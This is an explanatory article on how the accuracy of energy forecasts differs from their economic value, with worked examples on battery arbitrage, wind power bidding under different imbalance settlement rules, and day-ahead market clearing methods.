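# Accuracy and economic value of energy forecasts, from wind power trading to battery arbitrage

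## Electricity markets, batteries and three ways a forecast can be good

An energy forecast estimates a future quantity in the power system, such as tomorrow's output from a wind farm or the price of electricity in each hour of the coming day. Forecasters usually judge their work by its average error. Their customers use forecasts to decide how much wind power to sell, how many power stations to keep ready or when to charge a battery, and the forecast with the smaller error does not always lead to the better decision. Forecast quality is how closely forecasts match what happened, regardless of how they are used, while forecast value is the money someone gains or saves by using them to make decisions.

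Electricity markets are convenient for studying the difference. Traders must commit by fixed deadlines and prices are public afterwards, so a researcher can calculate what a trader would have earned by using a given forecast.

### From the midday auction to the settlement of errors

Supply and demand on a power grid have to match at every moment, but many power stations need hours of notice, so Europe trades electricity in stages. *Sequence of market-based transactions in the German power market*, a diagram by the German think tank Agora Energiewende, begins with forward markets, where producers and large buyers sign contracts years to weeks before delivery.

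The next market is the day-ahead market, an auction around noon that sets a price for each delivery period of the following day. According to EPEX SPOT (2024), an exchange that runs the auction in much of western and northern Europe, the order book closes at 12:00, bidding is blind, and results appear from 12:57. The auction accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until they cover demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Wind farms burn no fuel, so their offers are among the first accepted, and a forecast of strong wind can lower the price before any of that power is generated. *The role and value of wind power forecasts in electricity markets* (Pinson, 2013) gives the horizon of these forecasts as 13 to 37 hours. SDAC (2025), the partnership that couples Europe's day-ahead auctions, replaced hourly delivery periods with 15-minute ones from the delivery day of 1 October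 2025, so a trader now faces 96 prices a day instead of 24.

Forecasts generally improve as delivery approaches, and traders can act on the newer forecasts in the intraday market, which follows the auction. In Germany, they can trade continuously until 30 minutes before delivery, or five minutes before within a single control area (the region that one grid operator balances), according to SMARD, the German network regulator's market-data site. In the Nordic market that Pinson described in 2013, trading stopped an hour before delivery.

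After that the transmission system operator, the company that runs the high-voltage grid, calls on reserves to fill any gap. Traders whose deliveries differed from their traded schedules then pay or receive the imbalance price for the difference, which in Germany is settled in 15-minute intervals. Agora Energiewende describes the penalties as an incentive to keep to the schedule. A shortfall and a surplus of the same size may not cost the same, which affects what a wind producer should bid.

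Wind forecasts for Denmark on 25 December 2012 predicted more power than the country needed, and the day-ahead price for the hour from six to seven in the morning was negative, at the lowest value the market rules allowed. Wind production then fell short of the forecast by 18,684 megawatt-hours (MWh), according to Pinson, which was 45% of the wind energy predicted for the day and roughly what 4,000 Danish households use in a year. The auction had already set its prices, so the shortfall had to be covered at the balancing stage.

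Different parties need different forecasts. At noon, a wind producer needs an estimate of its own output, and later it needs newer estimates to correct its position. The system operator needs a forecast of total wind output in its region to decide how much reserve to hold. A battery owner needs a price forecast, because wind matters to the owner only through its effect on prices.

### How a battery earns money

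A grid battery's power rating, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which it can charge or discharge, and its energy capacity, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the amount it can hold. Capacity divided by power gives the duration, the number of hours it takes to fill or empty the battery. A cycle is one full charge and discharge. *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) compares two hypothetical 3 MWh batteries, one rated at 3 MW with a duration of one hour and the other rated at 1 MW with a duration of three hours.

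Batteries can earn money by helping to keep the grid's frequency and voltage steady. The income that depends most directly on a price forecast, though, is arbitrage: buying when electricity is cheap and selling when it is dear. The owner does not keep the whole price difference. In the calculations of Maciejowska and colleagues the battery stores 98% of the energy it draws from the grid and delivers 97% of what it has stored. The round-trip efficiency, the share of the energy bought that the owner can sell again, is the product of the two, about 95%. Use also wears the battery out, so a trading model has to put a price on each cycle. Maciejowska and colleagues set operating costs at 11.63 euros per MWh, once for charging and once for discharging. For the one-hour battery the profit on each MWh of capacity is then

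profit = 0.97 × selling price − buying price ÷ 0.98 − 23.26

If the owner buys at 40 euros and sells at 100, the sale brings in 97 euros and the purchase costs 40.82. After operating costs, 32.92 euros remain of the 60-euro price difference. An owner who buys at 40 euros needs to sell at about 66 to break even. When prices are flat all day, the owner would do best to leave the battery idle, but the battery in the study by Maciejowska and colleagues runs one full cycle every day.

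Duration matters because a three-hour battery cannot do all its buying in the cheapest hour. It has to spread its purchases and its sales over three consecutive hours each. On German prices for 2024, an owner who knew every price in advance would have made 109.05 euros a day per MWh with the one-hour battery and 86.33 euros with the three-hour one.

### What the usual error measures reward

The common measures of forecast quality are based on the error in each period, the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors extra weight. Bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome, so a positive bias means that the forecasts were too high on average.

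This example uses three invented price forecasts for a day with only three hours, whose actual prices are 40, 50 and 100 euros per MWh.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | MAE | RMSE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 40 | 50 | 100 | | | |
| Forecast A | 50 | 60 | 110 | 10 | 10 | +10 |
| Forecast B | 40 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 17.3 | −10 |
| Forecast C | 47 | 43 | 100 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 0 |

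Forecast A is 10 euros too high throughout. Forecast B is exactly right for two hours and misses the peak by 30 euros. The two have the same MAE, but B has a higher RMSE because the RMSE gives more weight to large errors. Forecast C has the lowest MAE and RMSE, and no bias.

The best forecast also depends on the error measure. Suppose that the price in some hour will be 40, 50 or 120 euros, each with the same probability. The median, or middle value, is 50 and the mean is 70. A forecast of 50 has an expected absolute error of 26.7 euros, against 33.3 for a forecast of 70. The RMSE, however, is lower for the forecast of 70, at 35.6 against 40.8. As Maciejowska and colleagues note, minimising the MAE generally leads to the median and minimising the RMSE leads to the mean. Raising a forecast by one euro adds a euro to the error for every outcome below it and subtracts a euro for every outcome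 above it, so the MAE is lowest where the outcomes split evenly. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a rare price spike raises the best forecast.

Two forecasters with the same knowledge can therefore publish 50 and 70, and each will be right by the measure they use. This matters in practice because electricity prices spike often. Neither measure accounts for how a wind farm or a battery will use the forecast.

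### Murphy's consistency, quality and value

Meteorologists have their own history of disagreement about what makes a forecast good. Allan Murphy, a professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer in the checking of weather forecasts against outcomes, tried to clear it up in a 1993 essay, *What Is a Good Forecast?* The essay blames the disagreement on a lack of clarity and separates three types of goodness:

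- consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement;
- quality, the match between forecasts and the corresponding observations;
- value, the additional economic or other benefit that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% but announces 60% to be on the safe side does not meet the first criterion. Murphy showed by example that this failure also affects the other two.

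Murphy held that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is inherently nonlinear and may not even be monotonic, so value can fall as quality improves. People who cite the essay tend to leave out its condition, which is that this can happen "unless the multifaceted nature of quality is respected". Quality has many sides, and a single error figure captures only one or two of them. *Forecast verification*, an online guide that a group of meteorologists maintains, lists nine attributes from Murphy's work, including accuracy (the size of the errors) and association (how strongly the ups and downs of the forecasts are related to those of the outcomes). According to the guide, forecasters have traditionally emphasised accuracy and skill (accuracy relative to a simple reference forecast), although the other attributes also strongly influence value.

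It also gives two weather examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value, because everybody already expects clear skies there. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts every one in the wrong spot would score very badly on most standard measures, yet it could be very useful to someone writing a public warning for the region.

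Maciejowska and colleagues constructed a similar pair for electricity prices. Two forecasts of the same day both have an MAE of 9 and an RMSE of 10, but a battery earns 24.68 euros by following the first and 0.16 by following the second. The first forecast's errors all have the same sign, so its curve runs above or below the real one and keeps roughly the same shape, while the second loses the daily pattern. In the invented three-hour day, the one-hour battery earns the least with the most accurate forecast, C. Forecasts A and B both put the lowest price in hour 1 and the highest in hour 3, and the battery earns 32.92 euros with either. Forecast C puts the lowest price in hour 2, so the owner buys at 50 euros instead of 40 and earns 22.72.

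### Perfect foresight and the value capture ratio

An amount in euros is hard to interpret without knowing how much could have been earned. Researchers therefore compare it with what the same owner would have earned knowing the true future prices, a benchmark called perfect foresight or, in some papers, the oracle. The value capture ratio is the revenue earned with a forecast divided by the revenue under perfect foresight. Forecasts A and B capture 100%. Forecast C captures 82% counting only trading income and 69% after deducting operating costs, because the same 23.26 euros are subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. Ratios from two studies are comparable only if the studies treat costs in the same way.

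Maciejowska and colleagues report profits for a pool of 192 price forecasts, from which the ratio can be calculated for each year. These are the figures for the one-hour battery, after operating costs.

| Year | Perfect foresight (euros per MWh per day) | Best forecast | Average forecast | Worst forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6.23 | 69% | 54% | 7% |
| 2021 | 47.43 | 92% | 86% | 71% |
| 2022 | 143.18 | 94% | 90% | 81% |
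| 2023 | 65.44 | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 2024 | 109.05 | 94% | 87% | 76% |

The ratios for 2020 were low mainly because price differences barely covered the cost of running the battery, so small mistakes took a large share of a small profit. The gap between the best and the worst forecast was €3.87 per MWh per day in 2020 and €19.19 in 2024. A low ratio can therefore go with a smaller loss in euros than a high one.

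The perfect-foresight benchmark also depends on assumptions about how the battery trades. The one in the table allows one cycle a day and assumes that the battery's own trades don't change prices. If the owner could run two profitable cycles a day, the maximum possible earnings would be higher, and the same actual earnings would be a smaller share of that maximum.

Zero on this scale means earning nothing, which is a very low baseline. A battery owner who followed only habit might already capture a respectable share of perfect-foresight revenue. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a stricter scale for weather forecasts, on which a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast scores 0 if it is no more useful than knowing how often the event happens in the long run.

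### Value comes through decisions

Palmer and Richardson open with Murphy's statement that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire value by influencing their users' decisions. They illustrate this with a simple model in which bad weather will cause a user a loss L unless the user spends C on precautions. If the probability of bad weather is p, the expected loss without precautions is p times L, so the user should act whenever p exceeds C/L. If precautions cost a tenth of the damage, the user should act whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

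They then scored two forecasts of summer rainfall in 2014 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One was a single high-resolution forecast, and the other was an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. The ensemble had the higher value for every type of user. The single forecast had no value for users whose precautions were either very cheap or nearly as expensive as the damage, who would have done better to rely on the long-run frequency and always act or never act. It did have value for users in between. The value of a forecast therefore depends on the user and the decision, and cannot be calculated from the forecast errors alone. This is a problem for companies, which, as Maciejowska and colleagues point out, often buy one forecast for their generation, trading and risk departments, each with its own costs.

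Two forecasts that lead to the same decision have the same economic value, even if one is more accurate. Forecasts A and B disagree about every price in the three-hour day, one is too high and the other too low, and B's RMSE is nearly twice A's. Yet both lead the battery's owner to buy in hour 1 and sell in hour 3. A forecast has value only if it changes a decision, so an owner who would have made those trades anyway gains nothing from either.

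## Why the most accurate wind forecast is not the best bid

At noon, a wind producer has to commit to an amount of energy for every period of the next day. The forecast with the smallest average error would be the best bid if a surplus and a shortfall always cost the same, but often they don't. When the costs differ, a short calculation gives the best bid, but only under particular settlement rules that much of Europe has since moved away from.

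### The bid with the lowest expected penalty

For a given hour, the producer sells a quantity in the auction (the bid), and its turbines later generate a different quantity (the output). If the output is smaller than the bid, the producer is short and has to buy the missing energy at an imbalance price above the day-ahead price. The extra cost per MWh is the short penalty. If the output is larger, the producer is long and sells the surplus below the day-ahead price. The discount per MWh is the long penalty.

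A short producer receives the day-ahead price for the whole bid, then pays the day-ahead price plus the short penalty for the part it could not deliver. Subtracting one from the other leaves

revenue = day-ahead price × output − short penalty × (bid − output)

For a long producer the same steps give

revenue = day-ahead price × output − long penalty × (output − bid)

As long as the producer is too small to affect prices, its bid changes only the penalty, not the day-ahead price times the output.

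Now suppose the producer raises its bid by one MWh. If the output turns out below the bid, the extra MWh costs one more short penalty. If the output turns out above the bid, the extra MWh saves one long penalty. Raising the bid therefore pays until the two effects balance, which happens where

probability that output is below the bid = long penalty ÷ (long penalty + short penalty)

The best bid is a quantile of the forecast, a value that the output has a stated probability of staying below. Operations researchers call choosing this bid the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing the demand. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) still treats the wind producer's offer this way, assuming that the producer cares only about average profit and cannot affect prices.

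In this example, a wind farm will produce 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 MWh with equal probability. The penalty is 30 euros for each MWh it produces below its bid and 10 euros for each MWh above.

| Bid (MWh) | MAE (MWh) | RMSE (MWh) | Average penalty (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 49.0 | 400 |
| 40 | 28 | 34.6 | 360 |
| 60 | 24 | 28.3 | 480 |
| 80 | 28 | 34.6 | 760 |
| 100 | 40 | 49.0 | 1,200 |

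The long penalty of 10 euros is 25% of the sum of the two penalties, so the best bid is the 25% quantile of the forecast, which is 40 MWh. Between 20 and 40 MWh, each extra MWh in the bid costs 30 euros with a probability of 20% and saves 10 euros with a probability of 80%, an average gain of 2 euros. Between 40 and 60 MWh, each extra MWh loses 6 euros on average. Bidding 60 MWh, the mean and median of the forecast, gives the lowest MAE and RMSE but earns 120 euros less on average than bidding 40 MWh. At a day-ahead price of 50 euros per MWh, the farm would earn an average of 2,520 euros by bidding 60 MWh and 2,640 euros by bidding 40 MWh.

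Bids of 40 and 80 are equally wrong by both error measures, but the higher bid costs more than twice as much.

A more accurate forecast can still save money, even when the producer doesn't make the best bid. On a day when a better forecast rules out the extremes and leaves 40, 60 and 80 MWh equally likely, bidding 40 loses 200 euros on average and bidding 60, the middle value, loses 267. Even the best bid based on the vaguer forecast loses 360 euros on average.

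### Pinball loss, an error measure in euros

The pinball loss measures the error of a quantile forecast. For a forecast of the 25% quantile, it counts each MWh of output above the forecast as 0.25 and each MWh of shortfall as 0.75. The weights change with the quantile but always add up to one.

Multiplying these weights by 40 euros, the sum of the two penalties, gives the producer's penalties of 10 euros for each MWh of surplus and 30 euros for each MWh of shortfall. A bid of 40 MWh has an average pinball loss of 9 MWh, or 360 euros, and a bid of 60 MWh has one of 12 MWh, or 480 euros. Ranking forecasts by this measure of quality therefore also ranks them by the money the producer loses. In this problem, forecast quality and value differ only when the error measure does not match the decision.

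At the 50% quantile, both weights in the pinball loss are 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error. If the short and long penalties are equal, the forecast with the lowest MAE therefore loses the least money.

A forecast that suits one producer's decision can be wrong for another's. If the penalties were reversed, 10 euros for a shortfall and 30 for a surplus, the best bid would be 80 and a bid of 40 would lose 760 euros. The penalties can also change from hour to hour, which changes both the right quantile and how much money is at stake. No single quantile works in all these cases, but a forecast that gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes does, because each user can read off the quantile they need.

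In *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007) accepted that more accurate single-value forecasts can reduce penalties, but argued that a wind producer who also knows how uncertain the forecast is can choose better bids and raise revenue further. They derived bidding strategies from these probabilistic forecasts and the producer's sensitivity to imbalance costs, and tested them on a wind farm selling in the Dutch market over a year. By 2013, Pinson was describing probabilistic forecasts as the best input both for producers' offers and for clearing the market.

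### Penalties that the producer has to guess

In practice, the producer bids at noon and learns both penalties only after delivery, not beforehand as assumed so far. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2025) describes the older two-price settlement, under which producers pay a penalty only for deviations that add to the whole system's imbalance. If the system is short, a farm with a surplus reduces the imbalance and pays no penalty. So in any one period only the short penalty or only the long penalty applies, and the producer cannot be sure which when it bids.

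If the penalties vary independently of the farm's output, the formula still works well with their averages, but the producer has to estimate them. A producer that swapped the 30 and the 10 would bid 80 and lose 760 euros, compared with 480 if it had ignored the penalties and bid the middle of its forecast. Muñoz, Pinson and Kazempour (2022), in *Online Decision Making for Trading Wind Energy*, note that producers generally know neither the true distribution of their output nor the best quantile.

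It is also doubtful that a farm's forecast errors are independent of the imbalance price. Neighbouring farms share the same weather, and Deen (2019) points out in a Delft master's thesis, *Increasing the Market Value of Wind Power Using Improved Stochastic Process Modeling*, that wind producers are often wrong collectively, which causes large imbalances on the grid. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) lists renewable output and its forecast errors among the influences on the British imbalance price. A farm is then most likely to be short when shortfalls are most expensive.

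Suppose the example changes so that the short penalty is 75 euros when the farm's output is 20 or 40 MWh and zero otherwise, while the long penalty is 50 euros when the output is 100 and zero otherwise. The average penalties are still 30 and 10, so the formula still gives a bid of 40. But a bid of 40 now loses 900 euros on average, while a bid of 20 loses 800. The best bid is therefore no longer 40, even though the wind forecast and the average penalties are the same as before.

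*Trading Stochastic Production in Electricity Pools*, a chapter of the textbook *Integrating Renewables in Electricity Markets* (Morales, Conejo and colleagues, 2014), starts with closed formulas for the best offer, which hold under certain assumptions about the probabilities of output and prices. It then drops those assumptions and uses stochastic programming, in which the producer lists possible combinations of output and prices, gives each a probability and searches for the bid with the best average result. The comparison of 20 with 40 is a very small stochastic programme with five scenarios. The weakness of stochastic programming is that somebody has to supply the scenarios, including how wind and prices move together.

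Others kept closer to the formula and tried to limit losses from bad price forecasts. Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, used forecasts of both wind and market quantities. According to Bruninx and colleagues, they also constrained the bid to avoid large imbalances.

### One imbalance price for everyone

The newsvendor formula assumes that deviations are never profitable. Under two-price settlement, a producer's deviation settles at the day-ahead price at best. Many European markets now use a single imbalance price for surpluses and shortfalls alike, so a producer with a surplus when the system is short is paid more than the day-ahead price for it.

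Great Britain made the change in November 2015, according to *Speculative Imbalance Positions by Non-Physical Traders* (2026), a study of traders who own no power stations and deliberately take imbalance positions. *Have wind and solar energy increased electricity price volatility?* (2026) notes that pricing rules still differ between countries because system operators and regulators have significant discretion over them.

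With one price, the producer's revenue is

revenue = (day-ahead price − imbalance price) × bid + imbalance price × output

Expected revenue changes linearly with the bid, so the best bid is either full capacity or zero. If the producer expects the day-ahead price to be higher than the imbalance price, each additional MWh it bids adds to expected revenue, and it should sell its full capacity in the auction. If it expects the imbalance price to be higher, it should sell nothing in the auction and deliver everything as a surplus.

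*Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (Browell, 2017) states that "there is no need to forecast the level of wind generation". The producer instead needs the probability that the system will be short. Suppose the day-ahead price is 50 euros and the imbalance price will be 80 if the system is short and 40 if it is long. Each MWh sold but not delivered then costs 30 euros in the first case and earns 10 in the second, so overselling pays if the probability of a short system is below 25%. This is the same ratio of 10 out of 40 as before, but the producer now compares it with a probability about the system instead of its own turbines. Browell interprets it as a cost/loss ratio, like the one used to decide when to take precautions against bad weather.

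The average gain from bidding away from the forecast can be small compared with the risk. If the probability of a short system is 20%, a farm with a capacity of 100 MW should bid 100 MWh for the hour. If it then generates 60 MWh, it gains 400 euros when the system is long and loses 1,200 when the system is short, for an average gain of 80 euros. Browell's method reduces this risk by limiting how far the bid may depart from the forecast.

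Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi (2026), in *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?*, tested a more selective approach on data from April 2025 to February 2026 for western Denmark and for the joint German and Luxembourg market. In western Denmark the day-ahead price was above the imbalance price in most periods, with a median difference of 16.70 euros per MWh. The mean difference was minus 3.30 euros per MWh because the imbalance price occasionally rose sharply. Overselling by one MWh in every period would therefore have made money in most periods but lost money overall. A forecast that usually gets the direction of the price difference right could still be a bad basis for trading.

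Heiser and colleagues use one model to predict the direction of the price difference, and the producer bids something other than its wind forecast only when the evidence is strong enough. They chose that threshold based on the profit it produced on past data. A second model sets how far the bid departs from the forecast. They tested the method on a 7.2 MW wind farm, with and without an electrolyser, which turns electricity into hydrogen and can absorb some of the surplus. In western Denmark, the farm with the electrolyser made 7% more profit than it would have by always bidding the forecast.

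The method departed from the forecast in about 39% of hours, and it was right and wrong about the direction almost equally often (19.5% and 19.6% of all hours). It still made money because it gained an average of about 213 euros in the hours it got right and lost an average of about 133 euros in the hours it got wrong.

That profit came with more risk, as the average result in the worst 5% of hours was 19% worse than with forecast bidding. An all-or-nothing rule based on the same predictions earned slightly more on average, but its worst hours were far worse. Heiser and colleagues retrained their models every week, but the gains still shrank or vanished when market conditions differed from those in the training data. In one such week in Denmark, the farm without an electrolyser lost roughly all the profit that forecast bidding would have made.

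The 7% figure also depends on the electrolyser's operator knowing the imbalance price exactly when deciding how much hydrogen to make. Heiser and colleagues then tested imperfect forecasts. The profit advantage over a farm without an electrolyser disappeared at an MAE of about 46 euros per MWh when the errors were spread randomly over the hours, and at about 60 when they were concentrated in a few price spikes. The operator mostly needs to know whether electricity is worth more as power or as hydrogen, and a large error during a price spike need not change the answer.

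### Producers large enough to move the price

All-or-nothing bidding has a further problem that matters only for large farms. If such a farm sells its full capacity but delivers half, the missing energy can turn a system surplus into a shortage. The imbalance price then jumps, and the producer pays that higher price for the energy it failed to deliver.

Bruninx and colleagues measured this effect for an offshore wind farm in Belgium, using data from the first half of 2024. They began with a rule that limits the expected squared difference between the bid and the output, which puts a ceiling on the bid's RMSE. The producer then bids as far from the forecast as the ceiling allows. In the five-outcome example, a ceiling of 34.6 MWh allows any bid from 40 to 80 MWh. The producer bids 80 if it expects the higher price in the auction and 40 if it expects the higher price in the imbalance settlement.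 With the tightest ceiling the bid equals the forecast, and without a ceiling the producer bids either full capacity or zero.

They then calculated profits with historical imbalance prices held fixed, and looser ceilings always earned more. Next, they used the actual offers of balancing energy to work out how the farm's own deviations would have changed the imbalance price. With these recalculated prices, all-or-nothing bidding lost money over the half-year, while a modest departure from the forecast still earned more than bidding the forecast. The farm in these tests knew the historical day-ahead and imbalance prices in advance, so poor price forecasts cannot explain the loss. The system's imbalance was within 100 MW in either direction almost 58% of the time, and Belgian offshore farms are larger than 100 MW.

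A simple model shows why a small departure can pay when a large one does not. Suppose the imbalance price rises in proportion to the farm's own shortfall and falls in proportion to its surplus. The cost of a deviation then grows with its square, and the best bid is

best bid = mean forecast + expected price difference ÷ (2 × price effect)

Here the price difference is the day-ahead price minus the imbalance price as it would be without the farm's deviation. If that difference is 5 euros and each MWh of deviation moves the imbalance price by 0.25 euros, the farm with a mean output of 60 MWh should bid 70. On average, this earns 25 euros more than bidding 60, while bidding 100 earns 200 euros less than bidding 60. If the expected difference is zero, the best bid is the mean forecast. This forecast also has the lowest RMSE, so squared error is then the right accuracy measure for this kind of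 producer.

A very large producer also affects the day-ahead price. Singhal, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Bid as a Price-Maker Wind Power Producer*, simulated a trader selling the output of all the wind turbines in the area of the German grid operator 50Hertz, about 20 of the country's 68 gigawatts of wind capacity. Suppose such a trader sells 10,000 MWh at 50 euros per MWh, and each further MWh lowers the price by a tenth of a cent. Selling one more MWh brings in 50 euros but reduces revenue from the other 10,000 by 10 euros, a net gain of 40 euros. The trader should compare that gain with the expected imbalance price.

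In the simulation, which ran from July 2022 to March 2024, a strategy that learned from its own past revenue at first trailed bidding the forecast, then overtook it. Noisier forecasts lowered the strategy's revenue. Singhal and colleagues made the price forecasts by adding noise to the true prices, so trading may be harder in practice.

In Deen's study of a 147.6 MW Belgian offshore wind farm, only one of the advanced strategies earned more than bidding the forecast. That strategy modelled how wind, prices and the farm's influence on prices vary together, and it raised revenue by 1.17%, including the benefit of switching to a different wind forecast. The strategy that ignored the farm's influence on the imbalance price had by far the highest expected revenue when the calculation also ignored that influence, but it sharply reduced revenue when the calculation included it.

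## How much wind a market should schedule: the work of Morales and colleagues

A wind producer chooses its bid to raise its own profit, while the operator that clears the market for the whole system must decide how much wind to count on when scheduling other power stations. If it schedules too much wind, other stations have to make up the shortfall at short notice, which is expensive. If it schedules too little, the system pays other stations to prepare to generate power that the wind then supplies. Scheduling the mean of the wind forecast, the obvious choice, is often not the cheapest.

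### Why scheduling the mean can cost more

Suppose demand in some hour is 100 MWh and the wind farms will produce either 20 or 60 MWh, with equal probability. Other stations charge 35 euros per MWh for power scheduled the day before and 60 euros for extra power at short notice. If they cut back, they save only 25 euros per MWh, because they have already committed part of the cost.

A market that schedules the mean wind output of 40 MWh buys 60 MWh from the other stations for 2,100 euros. Half the time, 20 MWh of wind is missing, and replacing it costs 1,200 euros. The other half of the time, the stations cut back by 20 MWh, which saves 500 euros. The average cost is 2,100 + 600 − 250 = 2,450 euros.

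| Wind scheduled (MWh) | Scheduled power (euros) | Extra power, average | Saved by cutting back, average | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,800 | 0 | 500 | 2,300 |
| 40 | 2,100 | 600 | 250 | 2,450 |
| 60 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 0 | 2,600 |

Scheduling 20 MWh is 150 euros cheaper than scheduling the mean. A missing MWh costs 25 euros more than it would have cost the day before, while a surplus MWh wastes only 10 euros, so the optimal-quantile rule for wind bids, which also applies here, gives a low schedule. The average cost would be 2,100 euros with a perfect forecast, so uncertainty adds 350 euros if the system schedules the mean and 200 euros if it schedules 20 MWh.

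All three rows use the same forecast. The MAE is 20 MWh in each, and the RMSE is lowest for the mean, so neither measure can be used to find the cheapest schedule. If extra power cost 40 euros instead of 60, scheduling 60 MWh would be cheapest.

### Three ways to clear the day-ahead market

A real system has many stations and a network with limited capacity, so nobody can read the best quantity of wind to schedule off a small table. *Electricity market clearing with improved dispatch of stochastic production* (Morales González, Zugno and colleagues, 2014) shows how to calculate it. (The first author is the Juan Morales of the textbook on renewables in electricity markets.) The paper models a day-ahead auction followed by a balancing stage, in which the operator can pay flexible stations to produce more, let them produce less, discard wind power or, as a last resort, cut off some customers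 (load shedding) at a very high price.

They compared three ways of clearing the auction:

- Conventional clearing is the ordinary auction, with wind entered at its expected output. It leaves out the cost of balancing.
- Stochastic clearing applies stochastic programming to the whole system. The operator chooses the schedule of every station so that the day-ahead cost plus the balancing cost, averaged over a set of wind scenarios, is as low as possible.
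- Improved clearing keeps the conventional auction but replaces the expected wind output with a different limit, the one that leads to the lowest total cost on average.

Finding the limit for improved clearing takes an optimisation on two levels, known as a bilevel programme:

choose the wind limit that minimises: day-ahead cost + average balancing cost over all scenarios

where the schedule is: the cheapest day-ahead schedule with no more wind than the limit

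The lower level is the ordinary auction, which minimises only the day-ahead cost. The upper level accounts for both costs, but it can change only the wind limit. The auction then sets each station's output.

Standard software cannot solve one optimisation nested inside another. If the auction problem is linear, however, a set of equations and inequalities (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) holds exactly when a schedule is the cheapest, so Morales González and colleagues replace the auction problem with these conditions. Some of them are either/or statements. For example, either the scheduled wind equals the limit, or raising the limit would not reduce the cost. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 records which is true. The result is a single mixed-integer linear programme, which took less than 30 seconds to solve on a personal computer for a test system with 24 nodes.

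### A small system with one flexible station

Their example has 170 MWh of demand in one hour. A wind farm produces 50 MWh with a probability of 60% and 10 MWh with a probability of 40%, so its mean output is 34 MWh. One inflexible station offers 50 MWh at 10 dollars per MWh, and another offers 110 MWh at 30 dollars. A flexible station offers 100 MWh at 35 dollars. At the balancing stage it can add up to 20 MWh at 40 dollars, or cut its output by up to 40 MWh and pay back 34 dollars for each MWh. Load shedding costs 200 dollars per MWh.

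Conventional clearing schedules 34 MWh of wind and meets the rest of demand from the two inflexible stations, because they are cheaper than the flexible one. If the wind is strong, the 16 MWh surplus is wasted, because the flexible station is not running and so cannot cut its output to make room. If the wind is weak, supply falls 24 MWh short. The flexible station can provide only 20 MWh of that, so customers go without the other 4 MWh.

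| | Wind scheduled (MWh) | Day-ahead cost (dollars) | Balancing, average | Load shedding, average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional clearing | 34 | 3,080 | 320 | 320 | 3,720 |
| Improved clearing | 30 | 3,200 | 320 | 0 | 3,520 |
| Stochastic clearing | 10 | 4,000 | −816 | 0 | 3,184 |

Improved clearing schedules no more than 30 MWh of wind because of the flexible station's limit. Between 10 and 30 MWh, each extra MWh of scheduled wind saves 30 dollars in the auction and costs 16 dollars on average at the balancing stage. Above 30 MWh, the flexible station cannot provide any more energy, so each extra MWh leads to load shedding in the weak-wind scenario and costs 80 dollars on average.

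The same data also include the cost of using other wind limits in the conventional auction and the errors of each limit when treated as a forecast.

| Wind limit (MWh) | MAE (MWh) | RMSE (MWh) | Average system cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 31.0 | 3,800 |
| 30 | 20 | 20.0 | 3,520 |
| 34 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 3,720 |
| 50 | 16 | 25.3 | 4,520 |

The quantity with the lowest MAE, 50 MWh, is by far the most expensive. The mean has the lowest RMSE but costs 200 dollars more than a limit only 4 MWh lower.

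Stochastic clearing also schedules 10 MWh of wind, but it costs 616 dollars less than the conventional auction with the same 10 MWh because it schedules the other stations differently. It takes 40 MWh from the flexible station, although the inflexible one is 5 dollars cheaper, so that the flexible station can cut back by 40 MWh if the wind turns out strong. A conventional auction can't schedule a more expensive station ahead of a cheaper one, whatever the wind limit, so improved clearing saves only 200 dollars, compared with 536 for stochastic clearing. With a perfect wind forecast, the system would cost 3,080 dollars on average, 104 dollars less than with stochastic clearing.

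### Why stochastic clearing is hard to adopt

The flexible station that makes the savings possible can lose money. The day-ahead price is 30 dollars per MWh in all three cases, so under stochastic clearing the station sells 40 MWh at 5 dollars per MWh below its production cost. It recovers the loss only if the wind is strong and it can buy the energy back cheaply.

| Profit (dollars) | Conventional | Improved | Stochastic |
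|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible station, strong wind | 0 | 0 | 173 |
| Flexible station, weak wind | 3,300 | 800 | −200 |
| Flexible station, average | 1,320 | 320 | 24 |
| Wind farm, strong wind | 1,020 | 900 | 1,327 |
| Wind farm, weak wind | −3,780 | −600 | 300 |
| Wind farm, average | −900 | 300 | 916 |

An average profit of 24 dollars is a small reward for the risk of losing 200, and the inflexible stations do not face that risk. Morales González and colleagues warn that this could discourage producers from offering flexibility at all. The average profit is also positive only if the operator's scenarios are right, and the producers do not control those scenarios. Under conventional and improved clearing, flexible stations recover their costs in every scenario.

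Morales, Conejo and colleagues (2014) describe a stochastic clearing method in their textbook treatment, *Clearing the Day-Ahead Market with a High Penetration of Stochastic Production*. The method's prices likewise guarantee cost recovery only on average. They also present an alternative based on robust optimisation, which guards against bad cases within a chosen range of outcomes instead of averaging over scenarios.

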